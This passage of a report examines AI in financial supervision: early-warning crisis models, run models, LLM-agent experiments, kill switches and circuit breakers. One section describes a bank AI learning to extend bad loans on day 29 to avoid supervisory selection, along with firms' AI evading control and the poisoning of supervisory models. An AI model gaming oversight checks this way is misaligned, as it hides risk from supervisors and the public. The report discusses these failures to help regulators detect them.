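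A flexible model can also memorise the crises in its training data, so the important test is out of sample, on years or countries it has not trained on. Two well-known studies came to different conclusions. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) used data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. Most of its machine-learning models did better out of sample than logistic regression. The most important predictors were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates).

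*Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2019) used about 45 years of data on advanced economies. Machine learning often fitted past data very closely, but logistic regression forecast crises better when the models could learn only from earlier years. The shorter history may explain part of the disagreement, because a flexible model needs many examples and 45 years contain few crises. Either way, an authority should ask for a comparison with a simple model before it buys a complicated one.

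Even a good model will produce mostly false alarms, because crises are rare. At the rate of one crisis year in 43 given in the previous sections, 4,300 country-years would include 100 crisis years and 4,200 calm ones. A model that gives an alarm in 80% of crisis years and 10% of calm years would produce 80 correct alarms and 420 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct.

The alarm is still informative. The probability of a crisis is 2.3% overall, 16% after an alarm and about 0.5% without one. But an official who worked in one country for 43 years would see about five alarms, four of them false, and might well have stopped paying attention by the fourth.

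The authority can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the probability at which the model raises an alarm. The table shows three invented settings, again for 4,300 country-years.

| Threshold | Crisis years with an alarm | Crisis years missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,260 | 7% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 420 | 16% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 84 | 37% |

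With the high threshold, more than a third of the alarms are right, but the model misses half of the crisis years. With the low threshold, it misses very few but gives an alarm in almost a third of years. The right threshold depends on what the authority does after an alarm. If a measure costs the same each time and helps only when a crisis is coming, then at the medium threshold its benefit in a crisis has to be more than six times its cost to be worthwhile. Asking banks for daily instead of weekly liquidity reports probably passes that test, but forcing them to cut their lending might not, so that decision needs people who can look for other evidence.

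These figures are probably too optimistic. The rate of one in 43 includes every year of a crisis, while an early-warning model has to predict when a crisis starts. If crises last three years on average, only one year in 129 is the first year of a crisis. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in 17 would then be right.

Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that even if supervisors could monitor every threat and assign each a probability, they would still have to choose thresholds for all of them, and most of the resulting alarms would be false. They add that such intrusive monitoring could discourage risks worth taking. Their objection is strongest against a system that searches for every possible danger. A model that uses a few indicators, and whose alarms lead only to closer inspection, avoids much of the problem.

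An early-warning alarm is also much harder to learn from than the alert about the hotel loan. An official can check 3,000 loans this month and count the errors. An alarm about a crisis may take two years to prove right or wrong, and if the authority acts on it and prevents the crisis, the record will show a false alarm.

### Two failures that look like success

Suppose the number of loans that the hypothetical tool selects falls from 3,000 to 1,000 within a year. Banks may have become more careful, but their AI may also have learned to avoid selection. For example, a bank might use AI to decide when to give struggling borrowers more time while keeping expected losses low. Because the supervisor rarely asks about loans whose terms the bank changed before a payment was 30 days late, the system learns to extend doubtful loans on day 29. Nobody at the bank asked it to hide bad loans, and each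 extension may be legal.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms to have the advantage over the authorities, because an AI system trying to evade control has to find only one loophole, while the authority has to guard all of them. Firms also have more money to spend. CGAP adds that outsiders might "poison" a supervisory model by feeding false examples into its training data, or use a regulator's own chatbot to search for loopholes.

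The authority can't detect this failure by counting alerts, so it needs a measure that the firms' systems are not optimising against, such as later defaults. If alerts fall by two thirds and defaults stay the same, banks have probably learned to avoid triggering the tool. But defaults arrive late, and a bank can postpone them by extending the loans again.

CGAP suggests randomised audits, which work faster. If officials check 1% of the loans that the tool did not select, they have only a 1% chance of finding any particular disguised loan. But if a bank has disguised 500, the chance of finding at least one is more than 99%. Small random samples are therefore good at detecting large-scale evasion, which matters most for the financial system.

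CGAP also proposes occasionally changing the features the model uses and training it on deliberate attempts to deceive it. When the features change, honest firms can no longer predict what the supervisor will object to. Changing the features also conflicts with the right to appeal, since a precise explanation of one alert helps a bank avoid the next. A reasonable compromise is to explain each decision fully to the affected firm and keep the selection of random audits secret.

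Alerts can also become rare because the supervisor and the bank use the same model. The hypothetical tool flags a gap between the bank's estimate of its losses and the supervisor's. If both estimates come from one model, they will match even if the model is wrong.

Suppose a bank's model and its supervisor's model each miss 10% of bad loans. Out of 10,000 bad loans, 100 escape both models if their errors are independent, but 1,000 do if the models are identical, because the supervisor's model then catches nothing that the bank's model missed. Every other bank that uses the model would miss the same kinds of loans, and in a crisis those banks might also sell the same assets at the same time.

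A few companies dominate the supply of cloud and AI services, according to CGAP, so a supervisor and its banks may well share a supplier. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the high cost of training models and the scarcity of skilled people to concentrate the industry further. Sharing a supplier wouldn't by itself prove that the supervisor and the banks have the same blind spots on credit risk, because they can use it for very different tasks. But CGAP points out that an outage or a cyberattack at a shared supplier could disable both at the same time.

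### What independence costs

An authority can reduce the shared blind spot by choosing a vendor that the firms it supervises do not use. That requires another contract and security review, and perhaps means accepting a weaker product. Small authorities may have little choice. CGAP notes that most of those in emerging and developing economies outsource to a small group of global vendors. Using a different vendor also does not guarantee different errors, because vendors may train their models on much the same data.

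Some authorities build their own AI systems. South Korea's central bank runs a generative model called BOKI on an isolated network, mainly to protect its data. Building its own model reduces the bank's dependence on vendors but requires specialists who are hard to find. In a survey that CGAP cites, nearly 90% of central banks said recruiting had become more difficult over the past five years, especially in fields such as data science and AI.

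An authority can also use several models at once, but it then has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose two early-warning models each have the 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, with independent errors. If the authority reacts when either model gives an alarm, it catches 96% of crisis years, but false alarms rise to 19% of calm years and only about one alarm in nine is right. If it reacts only when both give an alarm, 60% of the alarms are right, but it misses 36% of crisis years. Real models learn from the same few crises, so their errors will overlap and the gains will be smaller. A person also has to find out why the models disagree, which takes time.

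Danielsson and Uthemann suggest benchmarking, or testing AI on defined tasks. A supervisor could assemble 500 old loan files with known outcomes, add some invented cases with unusual risks, and run every new version of a model on them before use. Such a test would have exposed the error about hotel loans if the files had included enough of them. Someone has to build the test, then keep it secret and renew it because vendors will optimise their products for any test they know. The test also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. In the SupTech report, 54% of authorities said they lacked the capability to assess AI-based tools, so many would need help to begin.

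An authority should ask firms which models they use, and for which decisions, before spending money on any of these remedies. Otherwise, it could pay for a second vendor and end up with the model that its largest banks already use. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only 24% of authorities collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

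## Estimating how much time people will have in a crisis

An authority that wants people to make a decision in a crisis needs to know roughly how many hours they will have. It can't estimate this from ordinary days, because firms pursue a different goal when their survival is in doubt.

### One day in a thousand

Danielsson describes financial firms as maximising profit subject to not going bankrupt, a rule he connects to a 1952 paper by the economist A. D. Roy. On most days bankruptcy is remote and firms pursue profit. On perhaps one day in a thousand, bankruptcy is close, and a firm will accept a large loss to raise enough cash to open the next morning.

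The figure of one day in a thousand is a rule of thumb. Naked Capitalism's *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (2024), a reprint of a column by Danielsson, starts from one systemic crisis in 43 years and adds that the intense phase of a crisis is short. Forty-three years contain about 15,700 days, so one day in a thousand allows for about 16 days of acute crisis. Danielsson also writes that on those days the usual people often do not make the critical decisions. An AI system that learned from a treasury desk's daily choices would therefore have learned the wrong goal for a crisis, and perhaps from the wrong people. In the original VoxEU column, he argues that regulation can't remove the switch to survival as the goal, because that switch comes from self-preservation.

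A firm that wants to survive a crisis also wants to sell early. Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm, had used several banks' money to bet on a few stocks. In March 2021 the stocks fell, and Archegos could not give the banks the extra collateral they demanded. The banks were left with large blocks of the same stocks, and each sale lowered the price for whoever sold next. According to Danielsson, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

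The banks' positions differed in size, so speed probably does not explain the whole gap. The collapse of Archegos did not cause a systemic crisis, but a bank that trains an AI system on episodes like this one will teach it to sell before other banks do.

### How fast events move

Danielsson sorts crisis events by speed. The table's last column is an inference from the lending examples in the opening section.

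| Time | What happens | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | AI agents react to data and messages | Nothing beyond the limits they set earlier |
| Minutes to hours | Firms withdraw cash, cut their risks and struggle to fund themselves | Stop a system, or approve a simple request they have prepared for |
| Hours to days | Lenders demand more collateral, clearing houses run short of cash, and the prices of closely linked assets drift apart | Judge a bank they already know |
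| Days to weeks | Authorities respond and firms take up the support | Hold committee meetings, change rules or laws |

Officials can turn this into an estimate for a particular bank. The invented bank in the opening section has £10 billion in cash. Suppose the central bank needs an hour to find out why withdrawals have risen, three hours to judge whether the bank is solvent, an hour to get approval and half an hour to pay, or five and a half hours in total. If depositors take out £1 billion an hour, the cash lasts ten hours and officials have time to spare. If automated treasury systems take out £1 billion every five minutes, the cash is gone after 50 minutes, before officials know why withdrawals have risen.

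Withdrawals rarely keep a steady pace, which makes early estimates too optimistic. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in cash, depositors take out £0.5 billion in the first hour, and the hourly amount then doubles every hour. An official who extends the first hour's pace will expect the remaining cash to last another 19 hours, but it will last about three hours and twenty minutes. Officials should therefore base the estimate on the fastest plausible pace and revise it as each hour's figures arrive.

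Officials can also need more time during a crisis. Danielsson gives the example of a convincing fake video about a failing bank, which can start a run before anyone has established whether the story is true, even though checking takes no longer than before. If a cyberattack happened during a crisis, decision-makers would already be in emergency meetings about liquidity. Creditors might also mistake a technical payment failure for a sign that the bank is insolvent. An authority that measures how long its staff take under calm conditions will therefore underestimate how long they need in a crisis.

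### A model of when firms run

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024; published in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2025) studies whether AI also makes runs more likely, which is a separate question from how fast they happen. It uses a game-theoretic model, in which each firm's best choice depends on what the others do.

In the model, many firms each decide whether to stay or run. The strength of the system is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the system fails if the share of firms that run is greater than θ. At θ = 0.3, for instance, it survives if no more than 30% of firms run.

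Compared with running, staying costs a firm *c* and brings it *b* if the system survives. With *c* = 4 and *b* = 10, a firm that stays is better off by 6 if the system survives and worse off by 4 if it fails. Staying is worthwhile if the probability of survival times *b* exceeds *c*, which means the probability must be above *c/b*, or 0.4.

To find that probability, the firm has to guess what the others will do. If every firm knew θ exactly, the model would often have more than one answer. At θ = 0.3, for example, a firm does best by staying if all the others stay and by running if they all run. The model therefore assumes that each firm has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, an approach economists call a global game.

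A firm whose estimate leaves it exactly undecided knows that the other firms' estimates are close to its own, but not whether they are higher or lower. It could be the most pessimistic firm, the most optimistic one or anything in between, so it has to treat every share of firms running, from none to all, as equally likely. The system survives if that share is below θ, which has a probability of θ. The firm is undecided when θ × *b* = *c*, so the threshold is θ = *c/b*. If θ is below the threshold, here 0.4, the firms run and the system fails. A system with θ = 0.3 would have survived if all the firms had stayed, so it fails because each firm fears that the others will run.

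In the model, AI lets firms exit faster. A share µ of the firms uses AI and always gets out in time, while the others rely on people, who get out in time with probability *p*. Danielsson and Uthemann credit the next step to the economists Sákovics and Steiner without deriving it. The following argument leads to the same result.

If every firm tries to leave, the share that succeeds is (1 − µ)*p* + µ. With µ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, this is 0.75. More generally, if a share *s* of firms of both kinds tries to leave, 0.75*s* gets out. The system survives if 0.75*s* is below θ, and because the undecided firm treats every value of *s* as equally likely, the probability of survival is now θ/0.75. A person's risk of being too late doesn't change the choice, because a failed attempt leaves the firm where it would have been if it had stayed. Setting the probability times *b* equal to *c* again gives the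 new threshold:

θ = (*c/b*) × [(1 − µ)*p* + µ]

With *c/b* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, the results are these:

| Share of firms with AI (µ) | Share that gets out if all try | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.40 |

A system of strength 0.25 survives when people make all the decisions and fails when half the firms use AI. People's slowness protects it, because many who want to leave can't do so in time, and knowing this gives everyone less reason to panic. The threshold doubles between the first row and the last, but crises would become twice as frequent only if every strength between 0 and 1 were equally likely, and a real system may stay well above 0.4 for decades.

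The formula also keeps *p* fixed, which probably overstates the effect of AI. If the fast firms take the available cash, people will find it harder to get out. If their success rate fell from 0.5 to 0.25 when half the firms adopted AI, the threshold would rise only from 0.20 to 0.25.

Danielsson argues that a private AI system is more likely to run if it expects official help to come too late, since the authorities still respond at human speed. Suppose every firm uses AI and a prompt central bank loan would cut the loss from staying in a crisis from 4 to 2, while the gain from staying in calm conditions remains 6. The threshold probability of calm, above which staying pays, then falls from 4/10 to 2/8, or 0.25. This is part of the case for a triggered facility, which starts lending when a preset condition is met.

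### Sharper signals and shared signals

AI may also give each firm a more accurate estimate of the system's strength, and give many firms the same estimate. Danielsson and Uthemann treat both superior information processing and common data as amplifying a crisis, but in different ways.

Suppose every firm uses AI, so the threshold is 0.40, and each firm's estimate can be off by up to 0.10 in either direction. A firm then runs if its estimate is below 0.38. This cut-off matches the threshold because, at a true strength of 0.40, exactly 40% of firms have an estimate below 0.38, which is just enough to bring the system down. If better AI reduces the maximum error to 0.01, the cut-off rises to 0.398. The table shows the share of firms that run in each case.

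| True strength | Errors up to 0.10 | Errors up to 0.01 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15% | None | Survives |
| 0.42 | 30% | None | Survives |
| 0.38 | 50% | All | Fails |
| 0.35 | 65% | All | Fails |

More accurate signals don't move the threshold, but they remove the warning. With the larger errors, withdrawals build up gradually as the system weakens, so a supervisor watching them has a chance to react. With the smaller errors, nobody withdraws until the system is almost at the threshold, and then everyone does.

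Shared signals can bring down a sound system. At a true strength of 0.46, independent errors of up to 0.10 lead 10% of firms to run, and the system withstands this easily. If all the firms rely on one model and one data vendor, they make the same error, so there is a 90% chance that no firm runs and a 10% chance that every firm runs and the system fails. The average number of withdrawals is the same in both cases. This comparison holds the cut-off fixed. With a fully shared estimate, each firm knows what the others see, and the model again allows either a run or no run.

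Firms can also end up sharing information without a common vendor. Danielsson describes how one AI system withdraws liquidity and moves prices, and other systems take the price change as new information and withdraw too. If the systems keep learning from such episodes, they train one another, although nobody designed them to. They could learn to absorb shocks together or to withdraw together, and supervisors may not see which until the next shock.

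### Silicon Valley Bank and the speed of people

The formula's result comes from the speed of exit and doesn't require AI to be intelligent, so people who withdraw faster have the same effect. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 1 and no firm uses AI, the threshold still goes from 0.20 to 0.40.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many technology companies among its customers, shows how quickly depositors can already withdraw their money. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed it. Together, the two amounts were about 85% of its deposits. The depositors were largely companies whose managers and investors knew one another, shared warnings and could move money online.

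Before the closure, depositors withdrew a little under 30% of the money they wanted to take out. Two days later the government guaranteed all the deposits, so those who came too late lost nothing. They could not have known that on the Thursday, and in the model's terms they acted on the loss they feared.

The example weakens the claim that AI will transform runs, because AI matters less where people are already fast. If *p* is 0.9, replacing every person with AI raises the threshold only from 0.36 to 0.40. Earlier technologies also sped up markets. Danielsson notes that the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 cut the time for news to travel between the London and New York markets from about ten days to almost nothing.

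AI could still remove the pauses that people need. At Silicon Valley Bank, the night between Thursday and Friday gave officials some hours to prepare for the next wave of withdrawals. If depositors' automated treasury systems had all triggered withdrawals on Thursday morning, they could have submitted the requests within minutes, up to the limits of the payment system. An authority that uses March 2023 to estimate its available time should therefore exclude that night.

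### Experiments with artificial investors

The model assumes that AI systems choose sensibly between staying and running. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this by putting AI agents in place of a mutual fund's investors.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1 immediately. Staying pays 2θ later if nobody redeems, where θ now measures the strength of the economy. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the cost. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave and about 0.79 if all 29 others leave. All 30 should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between those values, each investor's best choice depends on how many others redeem.

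One set of agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Anand and colleagues trained these agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. In the other set, each investor was a separate copy of R1, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which read a description of the fund and decided once. The researchers ran that experiment three times, with settings that minimized randomness.

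Both kinds of agent behaved correctly where the right choice did not depend on the others. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56, but the LLMs split. At θ = 0.55 they calculated correctly how many others would have to redeem before staying became a mistake, but they disagreed about how many would. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to be cautious or because they planned for the worst case.

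Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average return was the same as before. The LLMs barely changed their behaviour, but the Q-learning agents kept redeeming up to about θ = 0.85, well into the range where staying was clearly better.

The agents redeemed even where staying was clearly better, because a few unlucky defaults had lowered their estimates too far. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves, and redeeming is worth 1. After each default, an agent cuts its estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, and the agent starts to redeem. From then on it stays only when it experiments, and it experiments less as training goes on, so it seldom discovers its mistake. When the fund could also run out of money for redemptions, the agents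 redeemed up to about θ = 0.95. When a default still paid investors 0.75, the agents no longer redeemed in the range where staying was clearly better.

This danger differs from the one in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, where firms run because they correctly fear one another. The Q-learning agents ran from a fund that was worth staying in. A supervisor who knows only that a firm "uses AI" cannot tell which danger to expect. Anand and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how firms train them.

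The LLM results are evidence against the simplest argument about similar models, which is that they will act alike. Thirty copies of one model, given identical instructions, did not act alike in the middle range of θ. Their reasoning became more alike when each received a private, slightly inaccurate signal about θ. At θ = 0.55, all 30 then reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and 16 redeemed because their own signals were low. The withdrawal was partial, despite the shared reasoning, because the copies had different information. If they had also received the same signal, they might have moved together.

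R1 dates from 2025, and newer models may predict their counterparts' behavior differently. Wording also mattered, as fewer of the LLMs chose the equivalent of redeeming when Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and investors. The bank experiments by Fu and colleagues ended in failure far more often, but their conditions correspond to the middle range here. Neither study measured how many minutes a run would take.

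Central banks are preparing tests closer to real markets. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios. The project will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules and look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated. BIS also plans to study how the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The project began in June 2026, and its launch page gives no results.

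A comparison that varies the model and the data separately would be most useful to an authority. If correlated selling comes mainly from shared data, persuading banks to use different AI vendors would do little to slow a run.

### When AI absorbs a shock

AI can also give people more time. Danielsson writes that if a shock is not too serious, the best response is to absorb it and perhaps trade against it. An AI system that responds this way will keep lending, or buy while nervous people sell. Danielsson and Uthemann also accept that AI may absorb small shocks.

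In the invented figures on sharper signals, firms with poor estimates withdraw needlessly in 15% of cases when the true strength is 0.45, while firms with accurate estimates never withdraw. The better-informed system therefore has fewer false alarms and fewer forced sales. In a real market, a small shock that causes no selling also leaves banks with more capital for the next one.

The same accuracy causes the sudden exit once the system falls below the threshold, so a faster crisis could follow years of smaller disturbances. Wrong-way risk involves misplaced trust, but officials would also have less practice than if they had spent those years handling minor panics.

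### How much firms have handed over

How soon this matters depends on what firms let AI do. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. That figure doesn't measure how many trading decisions AI makes. A program that splits one large order into a thousand small trades adds a lot of volume, but a person may have decided to sell.

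Autonomous decision-making appears to be at an earlier stage. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, reported in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She based this on *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a standards body run by market participants. FMSB describes the use of more advanced AI in wholesale markets as relatively early. This is the industry's account of its own practice, but Danielsson, who is more worried, gave a similar description in December 2025, when he considered finance largely human in the loop, with some movement towards human on the loop.

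A run may start in bank treasuries rather than on trading desks. Treasuries manage liquidity, and Danielsson counts them among the largest users of AI in banks. If a treasury system can only recommend a withdrawal, the firm still moves at roughly human speed, but if the system can also send the payment, the firm becomes part of the share µ. A bank can make this change by altering a permission, without buying a new model. Breeden warns that the current pattern could change quickly and considers it unrealistic to expect a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent.

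The competitive pressure to remove human approval is strongest in a run. A bank that waits for a person to sign off while its competitors' systems withdraw risks ending up like Credit Suisse, which sold its Archegos positions later than some rivals and lost more than they did.

An authority that wants a realistic estimate should therefore ask banks and funds whether they use AI, how much money each system can move without a person's approval, how long that approval takes at night, and which prices or news would trigger the system. If ten large banks say their systems can each withdraw £2 billion without approval, the authority should plan for £20 billion to leave before any banker has made a decision.

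## Halting or limiting automated trading

Most share and futures trading was automated well before firms began to use AI agents, so markets already have ways to stop it when it goes wrong. The narrowest control blocks a single order inside one firm, and the widest halts share trading across a country. Regulators and exchanges designed these controls for conventional algorithms. Such algorithms always give the same answer to the same problem, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, but AI models may not.

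| Control | Who sets it | Who or what uses it | Speed | US rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and loss limits | The trading firm or its broker | The firm's software | Before the order leaves the firm | Market access rule | MiFID II, the main law on securities markets |
| Kill switch | The firm, and in the EU also the exchange | Usually a member of staff | Seconds, once someone has decided | No explicit requirement | Detailed rules under MiFID II |
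| Price limit on one security | Exchanges | The exchange's software | Immediate | Limit up-limit down plan | MiFID II, but each exchange chooses its thresholds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval | The exchanges' software | Immediate | Exchange rules | None for the EU as a whole |

Most of these controls are forms of pre-commitment. Only the kill switch normally waits for a person to decide.

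### Order limits and kill switches inside a firm

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the market access rule in November 2010. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

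MiFID II places similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. Its detailed rules also require a kill switch that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders on every exchange at once, and monitoring systems that alert staff within five seconds of a problem.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no adequate version of either control on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to exchanges. Old code on that server could no longer detect when an order was complete, so the system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders.

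From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the faulty function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not block orders. Knight had people on the loop who could see that something was wrong, but it had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

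They tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

Knight lost more than $460 million on about 45 minutes of trades, or roughly $10.2 million a minute. At a constant rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The true figure may be lower, because the failed repair made the problem worse partway through. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), which used the firm's first estimate of the loss, put its revenue in the previous quarter at $289 million. The full loss was more than one and a half times that revenue, and the loss after five minutes would have been less than a fifth of it.

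An automatic limit would have stopped Knight's orders much faster than any person could. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second, so software enforcing the limit would have stopped the orders in less than a second. Because the account held other positions, such a low limit might also have interrupted trading on ordinary days, and a firm has to weigh those interruptions against the rare disaster.

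Stopping also leaves a firm with the positions it has already built up. If Knight had stopped after five minutes of trading at its average rate, it would have owned about $390 million of unwanted shares and owed another $350 million of shares it had sold short. A person would still have had to decide how quickly to unwind these positions, and at what price.

In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC (2013) obtained a $12 million penalty from Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. One missing control was a comparison of the orders leaving the server with those entering it. That check works well against a program that repeats orders, but it would be of little use against an AI agent that misreads a news report and starts selling, because each of its orders would look valid. A limit on the total amount the agent can sell would still work, since it applies whatever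 the reason for the selling.

### Price limits and the flash crash

A firm's own limits cannot help when many firms sell at once and each stays within its limits, so exchanges also restrict how far a price can move. Under the American limit up-limit down plan, a share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry, the band is 5%, 10% or 20% on either side for most shares and can be wider for the cheapest. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

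The exchanges introduced these limits after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. One investment firm was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that the algorithm sold about 35,000 of these contracts, worth $1.9 billion, in the minutes before 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing their holdings bought only about 50,000.

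At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which is too short for a person to assess a market. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the US Senate that the contract reopened at 1056.75 and rose 3.8% to 1097 within three minutes. According to the futures industry association FIA, the pause works by letting new orders arrive and match the waiting sell orders. FIA also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

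The pause did not stop the algorithm that had been selling, which continued to sell into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This suggests that an exchange can sometimes halt a collapse without knowing which program is responsible, which is encouraging for the control of AI. But this is only one case, and some buyers may have returned simply because the price was low.

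The pause also applied only to futures, and some shares kept falling. According to *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011), the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but they fell to their low of one cent at 2:47:54. This could happen because some trading firms had to quote a price at all times and, as SIFMA explains, posted absurd ones when they didn't want to trade. The SEC later required quotes to stay within a reasonable range of the market price.

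Lee and colleagues suspect that the slowdown in New York made the crash worse, because automated orders probably moved to other exchanges that had fewer buyers. They also warn against changing the rules during trading. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash, so anyone who had bought at the bottom could lose their purchase afterwards. They think this makes traders less willing to buy in the next crash.

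In an earlier simulation, the same researchers varied the share of computer traders who follow trends. Once that share passed a threshold between 60% and 80%, orders gathered on one side of the market and trading broke down. This could happen even with well-designed traders, because they responded to the same information in similar ways. The main worry about AI agents that share a model or a data source is that they too will respond alike.

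### Market-wide halts in March 2020 and January 2016

The American market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered during the flash crash because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow. The exchanges later lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close now stops all share trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. In an emergency, the SEC can also suspend all share trading for up to 90 days unless the president objects, so people can still order a halt when the thresholds haven't been reached.

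The 7% threshold operated on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | When the halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Within minutes of the opening | −7.6% |
| 12 March | Within minutes of the opening | −9.5% |
| 16 March | At the opening | −12.0% |
| 18 March | Early afternoon | −5.2% |

On three of these days the index ended lower than when the halt began, so the pause did not reverse the decline. But the decline never reached 13%, and trading resumed smoothly each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

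China had a much worse experience with its breaker, which began on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index hit the 5% limit, and its fall reached 7% within about six minutes of trading restarting. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% only a minute or two after the restart, and the market closed after about a quarter of an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

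### The magnet effect

Many observers blamed the magnet effect. In the theory, which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out in 1994, traders who need to sell that day fear that an approaching halt will stop them, so they sell early and push the price closer to the threshold.

Suppose a trader has £10 million of shares to sell by the end of the day. Selling them all at once would lower her price by 0.3% and cost her £30,000. She could avoid this cost by selling slowly, but if a halt comes before she finishes, she expects the price to be 2% lower afterwards, which would cost up to £200,000. Using that figure, selling slowly is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of a halt is below 15%. When the index is down 2%, she might put the chance at 5%, so selling slowly has an expected cost of £10,000 and she does so. When the index is down 4.5% and a 5% fall triggers a halt, she might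 put the chance at 60%. The expected cost of selling slowly is then £120,000, so she sells everything immediately.

Other traders make the same calculation, and each sale makes a halt more likely. This resembles the run model in the previous section, where firms leave because they expect others to leave. China's thresholds strengthened this effect because, after the first pause, the index was only two percentage points from a full closure, compared with six points between the first two American thresholds.

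The fall had other causes besides the breaker. A temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and the currency was weakening. The CSI 300 fell by about 5% again on 11 January, when there was no breaker to prompt selling ahead of a halt. The Chinese case is good evidence that closely spaced thresholds are dangerous, but it doesn't show how much of the selling they caused.

AI could strengthen the effect. Market-wide halts are so rare that a system trained only on past prices would have few examples to learn from. But a capable language model could work out the trader's calculation from the published rules, and if a hundred systems did so, they might all sell at nearly the same distance from the threshold. An exchange could make the threshold harder to predict by varying it at random, but this would also make it harder for honest firms to plan. Widening the gaps between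 thresholds is a simpler remedy.

### The Bank of England's question about faulty AI

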